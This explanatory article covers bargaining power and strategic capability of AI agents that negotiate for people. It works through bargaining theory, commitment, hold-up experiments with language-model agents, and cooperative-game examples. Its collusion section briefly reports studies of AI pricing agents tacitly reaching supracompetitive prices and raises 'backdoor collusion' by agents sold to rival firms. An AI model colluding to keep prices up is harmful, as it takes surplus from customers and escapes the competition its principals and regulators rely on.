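# Bargaining Power and Strategic Capability of AI Agents in Negotiation and Collusion

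## What bargaining power is, and what changes when an AI agent bargains for someone

Bargaining power is a party's ability to obtain a larger share of the gain from a deal. The idea comes from economics and the study of negotiation, where people, firms or states bargain for themselves or send a human representative. It now also applies to AI agents, which are software systems that make offers and decisions for someone else. They usually run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) treat such agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for human principals. A principal is the person or firm for whom an agent bargains or sets prices.

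Large buyers already use AI agents to negotiate. Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), citing the vendors' own web pages, reports that Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate its "tail-spend" contracts, which cover many small purchases, with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar procurement services. Fu, Hanaki and Wang's *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026) adds two examples from retail: Nibble, a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing shop ASOS, and a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a Chinese online market for second-hand goods. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist recounts how Meta's agent Muse offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. Agents can also trade with each other, at least among colleagues. In *Project Deal* (2026), by Anthropic, which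 makes the Claude models, agents for 69 of the company's employees struck 186 deals over real belongings. Anthropic is now taking advice from law firms on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report.

### The bicycle

Suppose someone would sell a used bicycle for no less than 40 dollars, and a buyer would pay up to 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each still prefers a deal to none. The 60-dollar gap between them is the surplus, the total gain from a sale, whatever the price. At 50 dollars, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 50; at 90, the gains are reversed. The price only determines how they split the surplus, but if they fail to agree, they lose all of it.

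Sometimes there is no surplus to divide. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses between AI agents, with the seller's wholesale cost and the buyer's budget in the role of reservation prices. In some trials they set the budget at 80 percent of the wholesale cost. No price suits both sides there, and a competent agent walks away. (A budget is a rough stand-in for a reservation price. A buyer with 120 dollars in his pocket may still value the bicycle at 100.)

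Bargaining power also depends on what happens without a deal, which involves two things that people often confuse. The disagreement point is what each side has until they agree. In the bicycle example, the seller still has the bicycle in the shed and the buyer keeps paying for the bus. The outside option is the best alternative a party can take by leaving the negotiation, such as a different bicycle across town. Negotiators call this a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Formal models of bargaining treat the two differently because the buyer pays the bus fare every day the talks continue, whereas the other bicycle matters only if he would really go and buy it.

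### Position and capability

A price of 70 dollars, the starting point here, gives each side 30. The seller could get 85 instead in two quite different ways.

If a second buyer offers 85 dollars, the seller has no reason to take less from the first buyer. He must match the offer or lose the bicycle, and he still gains 15 dollars if he matches it. The second offer improves the seller's bargaining position without any skill on her part. Bargaining position is the part of bargaining power that comes from circumstances: outside options, patience, information, and the right to make the last offer.

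Even without the second buyer, the price can depend on which agent bargains for the seller. A mediocre agent opens at 80, the buyer answers with 60, and they meet in the middle at 70. A better agent notices the buyer's remarks that a shop charges 150 for something similar and that he has to cycle to work on Monday, so it opens at 110. The buyer again answers with 60, and they meet in the middle at 85. The extra 15 dollars come from strategic capability, the part of bargaining power that lies in the agent's skill at inference, planning and making offers. Capability can be hard to distinguish from position. If a friend of the buyer had told the seller about the 100 dollars, that information would be part of her position, but an agent that works the figure out from the buyer's messages is showing capability.

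Experimenters can separate position from capability because they write the position themselves. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) includes a prompt, the written instructions an agent works from, for a house seller in a strong position. Demand is high, the seller is under no pressure to sell quickly, the asking price is 240,000 dollars, and the lowest acceptable price is 225,000. These facts strengthen the seller's position without making the model a better negotiator. If two models get the same prompt and face the same buyer, a consistent difference in price reflects capability. The difference in price when one model gets a strong prompt and then a weak one reflects position, but only as much of it as that model manages to use.

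An experimenter can control how patient bargainers are by setting how much they lose from delay. Fu and colleagues ran a laboratory game in which two players took turns proposing how to divide 100 points, over at most three stages. After each stage, one player's points kept 60 percent of their value and the other's kept 40 percent. The player who kept 60 percent lost less by waiting, and so was better able to refuse a poor offer. Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Weg and colleagues (1996) in which changing people's outside options moved their demands in the direction that theory predicts, though not to the predicted level. A human bargainer's position therefore affects the price but does not determine it alone.

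The distinction also lets us define "exploitation" as a stronger agent taking more from a weaker one than it would get from an equally strong agent in the same position. Suppose an equally skilled agent for the buyer would have answered the opening of 110 with 30, for a midpoint of 70. The weaker agent answered with 60, which raised the midpoint to 85 and cost its principal 15 dollars. When a second buyer pushes the price to 85, there is no exploitation in this sense, because an equally skilled agent would also have had to pay 85. Zhu and colleagues measure losses this way. They pair two equally strong agents as a baseline, replace one with a weaker model, and record how much the buyer's payment changes.

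The baseline has to be measured, because equally capable agents do not necessarily get equal shares. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from three companies. When the same model played both buyer and seller, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen. In the bicycle example, those shares would mean prices of 76, 70 and 58 dollars. These prices give only a sense of scale, because the agents in the study also negotiated quantity and the buyer had private information about demand. But if we assumed a baseline of 70 dollars, a Qwen seller that got 58 dollars from a Qwen buyer would wrongly seem to be the weaker bargainer.

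### Collusion

Rivals on the same side of a market can gain power over the other side by not competing. Suppose two shops sell identical bicycles that cost them $40 each, and ten customers a week would each pay up to $100. If one shop charges $90, the other can take every customer by charging $89, and the shops keep undercutting each other until the price is near $40. This is the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. A single owner of both shops would charge $100, the monopoly price, which gives the sellers the largest joint profit. In most real markets, products differ and some customers leave as the price rises, so the competitive price is usually somewhat above cost and the monopoly price is below the most any customer would pay.

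Sellers collude when they jointly keep the price above the competitive level. Economists call such a price supracompetitive. Collusion is explicit if the shopkeepers agree to charge 90 dollars. It is tacit if they never communicate and the price holds only because each reacts to the other. At 90 dollars, with five customers each, each shop earns 250 dollars a week. A shop that cuts its price to 89 earns 490 in the first week. If its rival responds by dropping to 40 and staying there, the first shop earns nothing afterwards, so its total after two weeks is 490 dollars instead of the 500 it would have earned at the old price. Two shops that have learned to expect this response from each other can keep the price at 90 without communicating.

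Collusion weakens the customer's bargaining position because the second shop, once a useful outside option, now charges 90 as well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys studies in which independent AI agents produced this kind of result, reaching prices above the competitive level in repeated price-setting games.

### What is new when the bargainer is a language model

People have long hired estate agents and lawyers to bargain for them. A buyer and a seller who each hire a lawyer normally get two different people, but if they each use a commercial AI agent, they may well get copies of the same model, possibly without knowing it. Those copies have the same tendencies and blind spots. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shoppers' mistakes leave market prices undistorted only if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes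 may not be independent if millions of people use the same model. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells competing firms agents that happen to be good at keeping prices up.

A principal may also have little idea how good the agent is. Suppose the bicycle sells for 55 dollars. The seller is satisfied with a gain of 15 over her reservation price. She never learns that the buyer would have paid up to 100, so she cannot tell that equally skilled agents would have settled on 70. A human negotiator at least has a reputation and can explain what he was trying to do. Hadfield and Koh argue that even the people who build a language-model agent cannot be sure what it is optimizing, because training leaves its goals and behaviour opaque and instructions, like contracts, cannot cover every case. The instructions may also be brief. In Anthropic's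 *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, and each agent worked from a chat of about five minutes with the person it represented.

AI agents can also negotiate at a scale no human staff could match. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), whose work Liang and Xu describe, held a competition in which agents conducted 182,812 negotiations under prompts from 286 people. This scale allows a firm to bargain with suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a buyer's time, but it multiplies mistakes as well as gains. Conceding five dollars too much on one bicycle does little harm, but doing so on 10,000 purchases costs 50,000 dollars. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which sells such agents, calls it plausible that dealings between agents will outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands how to make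 them go well.

A person who delegates bargaining to software can also set part of her bargaining position herself. Liang and Xu distinguish the principal's economic patience, which depends on what she actually loses by waiting, from the agent's strategic patience, which she specifies in its prompt. A seller who needs the money by Friday can tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait all year. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people can gain by delegating to someone whose incentives differ from their own, and in later work the principal often chooses a delegate who is less desperate to agree. The choice is limited with human delegates, but Hadfield and Koh note that it is far wider with AI agents. They add that if both sides use this freedom, the result may be a race to the bottom in which deals fail and the surplus disappears.

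Even principals who want a fair deal can lose one this way. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer whose agents follow fixed mandates, such as a discount limit or a spending cap, and separately estimate what the goods are worth to the buyer. Suppose both principals tell their agents to split the gains equally. The seller's agent estimates that the bicycle is worth 130 dollars to the buyer and asks for 85, halfway between 40 and 130. The buyer's agent estimates 90 and will not go above 65. The sale fails, although both principals would have been happy with a price of 70. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the practical problem for companies already using such agents as deciding how much authority to give the software.

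### Six simplifying assumptions

Anyone who models a market full of such agents has to simplify, and six assumptions are common. One is that the two sides split the surplus equally, which puts the bicycle at 70 dollars. Another is that one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the other can only accept or refuse. A seller with that right asks for 99 dollars, and a buyer who prefers a gain of one dollar to nothing pays it. A third is that each agent has a fixed level of power, expressed as a bargaining weight between 0 and 1 that represents its share of the surplus. A seller with a weight of 0.75 gets 45 of the 60 dollars, which makes the price 85, and she gets the same fraction in every other deal. The fourth assumption is that agents use the bargaining position they have, so a seller with a rival offer of 85 never settles for 70. The last two are that the agent is a faithful copy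 of its principal, with the same aims and knowledge, and that all agents are alike, so one typical agent can represent the whole market.

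## Theory of how two parties divide a surplus

For years, economists tended to think they could not predict where between 40 and 100 dollars the bicycle's price would settle. They attributed the price to "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left it to psychological traits outside their model, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), a survey of the field. Later models derive a definite price mostly from the parties' circumstances and give skill only a small role.

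### Nash's solution and its weights

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, got a definite answer by assuming away differences in ability. His two parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences and "are equal in bargaining skill". He listed four conditions that a sensible outcome should meet, rather than modeling the haggling. No other deal may be better for both sides. If the two sides' situations are mirror images, their gains must be equal, which is how equal skill enters the mathematics. If they would pick a deal from a long list, they must still pick it after other deals are removed. The units used to measure each side's satisfaction must not affect the outcome.

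Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. For the bicycle at price p, the product is (p − 40) × (100 − p). It is largest at a price of 70, where it is 900, compared with 800 at 60 or 80. At 60 dollars, raising the price by 20 cents increases the seller's gain by 1 percent and reduces the buyer's by only half a percent, so the product grows. At 70, a small change in price raises one side's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. When each side values every extra dollar equally, as here, Nash's rule gives both the same profit.

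The rule also works without money, where an "equal" split has no obvious meaning. In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale of satisfaction and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60, and no other swap gives a larger product. An agent that negotiates delivery dates and warranties along with the price faces the same kind of problem.

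Attitudes to risk also matter, because Nash's measure of satisfaction includes them. Suppose the seller's satisfaction grows only with the square root of her gain, so that she values a coin toss for 60 dollars the same as a sure 15 dollars. The product is then largest at a price of 60 dollars, which is 10 dollars less than she would get if she were neutral towards risk.

Later theorists relaxed the assumption of equal skill by giving each side a weight. If the seller's weight is a, the price p that maximizes (p − 40)^a × (100 − p)^(1 − a) is 40 + 60a. A weight of 0.5 gives a price of 70 dollars again, and a weight of 1 gives the seller the whole surplus.

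The formula is easy to use, but a has to come from somewhere. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, call the weighted solution meaningless without a rule that supplies the weights, because a free choice of a can reproduce any price from 40 to 100. Their own rule comes from the psychology of perception, where Weber's law holds that people notice a change only if it exceeds a fixed fraction of what they started with. If the buyer tolerates a loss of 3 percent of his gain and the seller tolerates only 1 percent of hers, her weight comes to 0.75. (The result holds when both percentages are small.)

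### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the weights come from how patient each party is. The lecture slides *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018) build up to this model from a take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller, who gets almost the whole surplus. If the buyer can instead respond with one counteroffer, and neither party loses anything by waiting, the buyer gets the whole surplus because he makes the last offer.

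Gains are normally worth less when they come later. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a gain's value that remains after one round of delay. If the buyer's factor is 0.6, a gain of 60 dollars in the next round is worth 36 dollars to him now. In the two-round game, the seller therefore has to leave him 36 dollars, so she asks for 64.

Rubinstein removed the last round, so that the two sides can go on exchanging offers forever. Write d1 for the seller's discount factor and d2 for the buyer's. Let x be her share of the surplus when she makes the offer, and y his share when he makes it. She has to leave him exactly what waiting is worth to him, so 1 − x = d2·y. When he makes the offer, he has to leave her what waiting is worth to her, so 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting y = 1 − d1·x into the first equation gives

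x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

If the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.6, x is 0.4/0.46, or about 87 percent. She asks for about 92 dollars and he accepts at once, which leaves him a gain of 7.83 dollars. If he refused, he could gain 13.04 dollars in the next round, but that is also worth 7.83 dollars to him now. If he makes the first offer instead, the price is still about 87 dollars, so her patience matters much more in this example than who goes first.

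These equations assume that each side always makes the same offer. Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible if both sides ignore threats that the other would not want to carry out. A later proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce in their survey, finds lower and upper bounds on the seller's share and shows that they are equal. Let m be the worst share the seller could get when she proposes, and M the best share the buyer could get when he proposes. The buyer will accept anything better than d2·M, so m is at least 1 − d2·M. The seller can refuse and wait, which is worth at least d1·m to her, so M is at most 1 − d1·m. Together, these inequalities imply that m is at least the x in the formula. The same argument shows that the seller's best share is at most x, so her share must be x.

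When offers follow each other quickly, the advantage of going first disappears. The seller's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the rates at which the seller and the buyer lose value over time. This is a weight for Nash's formula with a meaning attached. If the buyer loses value three times as fast as the seller, her weight is 0.75 and the price is 85. Equal patience gives 70. (Between colluding sellers patience has the opposite effect, since it makes each of them less eager to undercut the other.)

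The result depends heavily on whether each side loses a fixed sum or a percentage with each round of delay. In the fixed-sum case, the buyer might pay two dollars a day for the bus. If waiting costs the seller one dollar a day and she makes the first offer, she gets the entire surplus, because she can always outlast him. If waiting costs her three dollars a day, she gets only two dollars of the surplus, and the price falls from 100 to 42.

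Binmore and colleagues note an exception to this result. If two people divide a dollar in whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division can be a stable outcome. They think this rarely undermines the result in practice. But AI agents can exchange offers within seconds, and a few seconds' delay usually costs their principals far less than a cent, so the exception could well be the normal case for these agents. Habit or skill, rather than patience, would then have to determine the division.

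### Two ways to count another offer

Suppose a seller whose cost is 40 dollars is bargaining with a buyer who values the good at 100, and another buyer has offered her 80. If an analyst treats this offer as her disagreement point, she is already assured a gain of 40 dollars, and an equal split of the remaining 20 gives a price of 90. If the analyst treats it as a threat to leave, the starting point is the price of 70 that the two would agree on without the offer. Since 80 is better for her than 70, the buyer has to match the offer, but he has no reason to pay more, so the price is 80.

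The two methods also give different prices when the outside offer is weak. If the seller has another offer of 60, the disagreement-point method gives a price of 80. Under the other method the price stays at 70, because nobody believes the seller would turn down 70 to take 60.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) explains how to choose the disagreement point in Nash's solution. It compares a model in which the parties settle because they prefer to agree sooner with one in which they settle because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to Nash's solution, but only if the analyst picks the disagreement point that fits the parties' reason for settling.

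If delay is the only pressure to agree, the right disagreement point is what each side has while the talks continue. The seller's other offer affects the price only if taking it is better for her than staying in the talks. If the pressure is the risk that an outside event ends the talks, each refusal might leave her with 80 dollars and the buyer with no bicycle. That outcome would be worse for him than for her, so he concedes more and the price rises to 90 dollars.

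Both pressures can operate together, and Binmore and colleagues give a formula for this case in their survey. If the risk of collapse is three times the rate at which delay erodes each side's gain, the seller's disagreement point is three quarters of the 40 dollars that the other offer would bring her, or 30 dollars. The two sides split the remaining 30 dollars, and the price is 85 dollars.

For a software agent, the choice depends on how the negotiation can end. If the agent can decide for itself when to accept a standing offer, 80 is the better prediction. If the platform may cut off the talks at any moment or the other agent may crash, leaving the seller to fall back on the standing offer, the prediction moves towards 90. If the seller rents the bicycle out by the day during the talks, the rent belongs in the disagreement point, even though it is not an offer to buy.

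The outcome also depends on when an agent can leave. The price of 80 assumes that the seller must hear one more offer before she goes, so the buyer always has a last chance to keep her. Shaked studied markets in which traders make binding deals by telephone and can leave right after the other side refuses. A trader there can present an offer as final, and the model has several stable outcomes, which differ in whether the other side believes the threat. An AI agent with two negotiations open at once may resemble those traders more than a seller at a market stall. The theory is not settled even for simpler cases. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached very different conclusions about outside options, which the 1989 survey calls "worrying".

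### Deals that private information prevents

All these prices depend on the assumption that each side knows both limits. Agents that do not know them can miss good deals, as in Xie's model, where two agents' estimates of the bicycle's worth left no price that both would accept. Better agents would still miss some. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both limits are private and neither side can be sure any surplus exists, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

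Both sides can gain by lying about their limits, the seller by overstating her minimum price and the buyer by understating his maximum. The seller will reliably report her limit honestly only if it doesn't affect the price she receives. One solution is to pay her the buyer's limit of $100 and charge the buyer her limit of $40, but then someone else has to supply the missing $60. Entry fees could cover the gap if everyone knew beforehand that a deal was worthwhile. But if some pairs would gain nothing by trading, a seller with a high cost or a buyer with little use for a bicycle would refuse to pay the fee.

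The loss can be large. In a textbook case, the seller's and buyer's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars. Even the best procedure completes only the deals with a surplus of at least 25 dollars. The bicycle sale, with a surplus of 60 dollars, would still go through, but a sale between a seller with a limit of 40 dollars and a buyer with a limit of 60 would fail because the surplus is only 20.

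Language models may bluff less than the theory assumes. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, haggle without knowing each other's limits. The agents reached a deal in about 92 percent of the cases where one was worth making, and in about 5 percent of the cases where the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value. Deng and colleagues caution that this success rate is not directly comparable with the theoretical bounds, because their agents were not perfectly rational and had no information about how likely each limit was. A high rate of agreement also does not prove skill, since an agent that gives in easily closes many deals.

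### Sending a tougher agent

Bargainers in Rubinstein's model ignore empty threats, but *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) centres on bargainers who can make binding commitments. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who wants to pay 16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so a seller who would accept 16,000 has to take it. A representative whose board has authorized no more than 16,000 has the same advantage, provided that the board cannot meet again in time and the seller knows this.

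The bicycle example shows when a fixed price helps a principal. Each principal can send either a flexible agent or one with a fixed price that the other side can see. Two flexible agents settle on 70. The seller's fixed price is 90 and the buyer's is 50.

| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent is fixed at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is flexible** | Price 70: seller gains 30, buyer 30 | Price 50: seller gains 10, buyer 50 |
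| **Seller's agent is fixed at 90** | Price 90: seller gains 50, buyer 10 | No sale: both gain 0 |

Against a flexible buyer's agent, the fixed price raises the seller's gain from 30 dollars to 50. If both principals send fixed agents, they lose the sale. The best reply to a fixed agent is a flexible one, so whoever commits first and proves it gets the 50 dollars. If both must choose without seeing the other's choice, and neither has a reason to yield, then in the symmetric equilibrium each sends a fixed agent two times out of three. The sale then fails 44 percent of the time, and each side gains under 17 dollars on average instead of 30. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd found a related problem for firms in 1987. When rivals compete through the quantity they produce, each owner gains by paying the manager partly for sales, but both firms earn less once both owners do it.

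Pretending to be patient does less damage than insisting on a fixed price. The buyer with a discount factor of 0.6 faced a price of 92 dollars. If he instructs his agent to bargain as if the factor were 0.9, and the seller's agent believes it, the price drops to about 72 dollars. If both sides pretend to be perfectly patient, the split approaches equality and the sale still goes ahead.

The main difficulty with a commitment is getting the other side to believe it. Schelling stresses that a commitment the other side cannot see is a needless loss of flexibility. An AI agent's claim that its limit is 90 proves little, because its instructions are usually hidden and its principal can rewrite them within seconds. A platform that displayed and locked the instructions would make the claim credible. A large buyer may be credible without such a lock. Schelling observed that a negotiator with many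 other deals under way can refuse a concession by pointing out that everyone else would want it too, and a company whose agent bargains with thousands of suppliers is in this position.

Intelligence does not always help in bargaining. Schelling noted that a threat has no effect on an opponent who cannot understand it. A sophisticated negotiator may also struggle to look as stubborn as someone who really is. A simple program that repeats one price could therefore get a better deal than a far more capable agent that recognizes when conceding is worthwhile.

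In a model by the economist Rasmusen, toughness makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, which pulls the shares towards equality. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, which the 1989 survey describes, bargainers can back down from a commitment, but when they make it they do not know how much they would lose by backing down. Talks can still fail, and increasing that loss does not necessarily make failure less likely.

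### One price, many explanations

If an observer knows both limits and sees the bicycle sell for 85 dollars, any of four explanations would account for exactly that price. The seller's agent may be skilled enough to earn a weight of 0.75. The buyer may be losing value three times as fast as the seller. Another buyer may have offered 85 dollars. Or the seller may have had a fallback of 70 dollars in talks that could have collapsed at any moment. Economists call this an identification problem because the data fit several explanations, and more data of the same kind would not help to choose among them.

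Deng and colleagues tried to measure their agents' patience in negotiations where both agents knew both price limits and the seller moved first. When the surplus was large, the seller got about 78 percent of it if the prompts told both agents to close quickly, and about 63 percent if the prompts told them to be patient. Rubinstein's formula converts these shares to discount factors of 0.28 and 0.59 if the two agents are assumed to be equally patient. But a seller with a factor of 0.9 and a buyer with 0.74 would also produce the 78 percent. The change in price is good evidence that the instruction mattered, but the price alone does not show how patient each agent was.

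Information can have an equally large effect. When Deng and colleagues kept both agents in a hurry but stopped telling the seller the buyer's value, the seller lost its advantage and the split was about even. An observer who did not know what each agent had been told could easily have attributed the difference to skill.

An experimenter can get around this by having the two agents trade roles while keeping everything else fixed, including their limits. Suppose agent A sells the bicycle to agent B for an average of 85 dollars over many trials, and B sells it to A for an average of 65 when they trade roles. The average of the two prices is 75 dollars, which is 5 more than the equal split of 70, so being the seller is worth 5 dollars. A's greater skill accounts for the other 10 dollars, which A gains in either role.

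This calculation assumes that the effects of skill and role add up. To test this, the experimenter also has each agent bargain with a copy of itself. If the assumption holds, both pairs should settle near 75. If A's copies settle at 85 and B's at 65, the seller's role is worth more to one model than to the other, and no single number describes either agent's skill. Liang and Xu's results for models that bargained with copies of themselves suggest that the role's value does differ between models.

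A company that compares its AI agent's prices with those its human buyers got a year earlier is comparing different negotiators, but suppliers' costs, order sizes and rival offers have probably changed over that year too.

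## How assumptions about power change the conclusions of multi-agent models

A price alone rarely shows where bargaining power came from, so people who model many agents usually assume a convenient division of the gains, such as an equal split. When one buyer and one seller bargain over a bicycle, a wrong assumption only misstates how much each of them gains. It causes larger errors when the shares the parties expect affect what they do before they bargain, or when other traders can join in.

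### Investing before bargaining

Suppose the seller could fit the bicycle with a child seat for the buyer's daughter. The work costs her 30 dollars and raises the bicycle's value to him from 100 to 150, so it adds 50 to the surplus. Nobody else wants the seat. If the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she raises her price by the full 50 dollars and fits the seat. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the price rises only from 70 to 95. She would recover only 25 of the 30 dollars, so she doesn't fit the seat, and they miss a joint gain of 20.

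The hold-up problem arises when one party must invest before bargaining over the gains. Watson and Wignall trace it to work in the 1970s by Klein, Crawford and Alchian and by Williamson. For example, a seller might be able to spend 30 dollars on a seat that adds 50 dollars to the surplus. Once she has spent the money, the buyer has no reason to refund it, so she will add the seat only if she expects to get more than 60 percent of the added surplus. A modeler who gives her a bargaining weight of 0.5 therefore predicts that she won't add it, while one who gives her 0.75 predicts that she will. If the buyer could also spend 30 dollars on something that adds 50, he would need more than 60 percent too, and no fixed split could give both of them enough.

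According to Schmitz (2012), a party's incentive to invest depends on the fraction of the returns it can capture in later negotiations. If the seller can choose how much to spend, she invests too little even with a 90 percent share, because she stops once another dollar of spending would add less than 1.11 dollars of value. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) cites a similar earlier result, that investment is inefficient unless the investor has all the bargaining power.

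However, more power does not always lead to more investment. Suppose a second buyer offers 85 dollars for the plain bicycle. If the seller uses this offer only as a threat to leave, the first buyer pays 85 dollars without the seat and 95 with it. The second offer makes the seller richer, but adding the seat now raises the price by 10 dollars instead of 25.

A contract can protect a seller who invests in adapting a product for one buyer. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a seller could spend 8,000 dollars on adapting a unit for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from 10,000 to 22,000 dollars. With no contract, the buyer named a price afterwards, and the seller could only accept or refuse. Under an option contract, the buyer could buy at 15,000 dollars or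 not at all. That price is worth paying only for an adapted unit, so the seller adapts and earns 7,000 dollars. Under a renegotiable option, the buyer could let the option lapse and name a lower price. In theory, this removes the seller's protection.

People do not behave as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment with the same kind of game (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), sellers invested in 41.5 percent of pairs without a contract and 67.2 percent with a renegotiable option. Yao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol instead of people. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one. When the experimenters separately told buyers that the seller had already adapted, no buyer offered more than 1,000 dollars.

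Anyone who assumed that agents bargain like the people they represent would have recommended a contract that left these sellers unprotected. To test whether the models were only reproducing a memorized textbook answer, Yao and colleagues also lowered the option price until the buyer would use the option even without the adaptation. No seller adapted then either, as expected from the payoffs. Removing the instruction to maximize profit made no difference. But these were one-off games, and a supplier who expects further orders may get better treatment.

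The power to name the price also helps only an agent that can use it. In another test, the investing agent was the buyer and named a price to a program that would accept almost anything. Opus and Sol played perfectly. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna could have earned $137,000 on average but fell $88,900 short, mostly because it offered far more than it had to. Its average shortfall dropped to $37,200 when the prompt explained how the program would react.

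### Agreeing on shares first

Hold-up arises because the parties bargain after one of them has invested. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular field. These two instead agree on how to share the revenue before either invests. The generalist then invests, followed by the specialist, and each bears its own costs.

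Suppose revenue, in thousands of dollars, equals the product's performance. Building performance x costs the generalist x²/600, and improving the product by x costs the specialist x²/1200. If the generalist's share of revenue is s, it does best to build performance of 300s, and the specialist does best to add 600(1 − s).

A generalist with all the power would give the specialist a third of the revenue, because that earns the generalist the most it can get, 200. If it took all the revenue, the specialist would add nothing and the generalist would earn 150. The table applies the solutions that Laufer and colleagues define to this case.

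| Rule for choosing the split | Generalist's share of revenue | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the generalist | 67% | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Best for whoever earns less (egalitarian) | 42% | 173 | 173 | 473 |
| Largest product of the two profits (Nash) | 38% | 162 | 187 | 487 |
| Largest total profit (utilitarian) | 33% | 150 | 200 | 500 |
| Same fraction of each side's best possible profit (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 30% | 140 | 210 | 510 |
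| Best for the specialist | 0% | 0 | 300 | 600 |

For the bicycle, the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all give a price of 70, and any price satisfies the utilitarian rule. In this example, they give different results because the split changes how much there is to divide. Customers who care about performance would do best if the specialist had all the power, but Laufer and colleagues find that when costs rise more steeply, the best product requires some sharing. They present the compromise rules as proposals for a fair division and do not claim that companies follow them, so a modeler who uses one as a forecast needs a separate reason to expect companies to follow it.

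Laufer and colleagues also let several specialists adapt the same model. Some invest in it, some sell it unimproved, and some stay out. With several specialists, one usually can't keep the product off the market by refusing a deal, as a lone specialist could.

### The glove market

A standard example from game theory shows how much one extra trader can change bargaining power. A pair of gloves is worth 60 dollars, but a single glove is worth nothing. Ruth owns the only right glove and Leo the only left one. They need each other equally, so they split the money 30-30. If Lena joins with a second left glove, Ruth can trade with either Leo or Lena, while each of them can still trade only with Ruth.

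If Ruth and Leo keep to their equal split, Lena gets nothing, so she can offer Ruth 35 dollars and keep 25. Leo can then offer Ruth 40. Both have reason to keep raising their offers until Ruth gets nearly all of the 60 dollars. The core is the set of divisions that no group of traders could improve on by dealing only with each other. Ruth and Leo can make 60 dollars without Lena, so they must receive at least 60 between them, which leaves nothing for her. Ruth and Lena can also make 60 without Leo, which leaves nothing for him, so the only division in the core gives Ruth all 60 dollars.

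The Shapley value instead pays each trader the average amount they add when the three arrive in random order. Ruth adds 60 dollars in the four of six possible orders where she doesn't arrive first, so she gets 40 dollars, or two thirds of the total. Leo adds 60 dollars only when the order is Ruth, Leo, Lena, so he gets 10 dollars, and Lena gets the same.

Leo's share falls from 30 dollars to 10 or to nothing even if he is exactly as skilled as Ruth. We can therefore infer little about a market with many copies of two agents from a bargaining weight measured between them. In a market with 100 right gloves and 101 left gloves, the core gives the whole surplus to the owners of right gloves, while the Shapley value gives them slightly more than half. If two left gloves disappear, the core gives the whole surplus to the owners of left gloves.

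The core is the better guide when traders can compare offers and change partners freely, as AI agents might on an open platform. Ruth and Leo would reject the Shapley division because it gives them 50 dollars in total, and they could get 60 by trading with each other. The Shapley value makes more sense as a rule that an organizer imposes for sharing a joint gain. Both calculations assume that Leo and Lena compete. If they bargain as one party instead, an equal split with Ruth gives Leo and Lena 15 dollars each.

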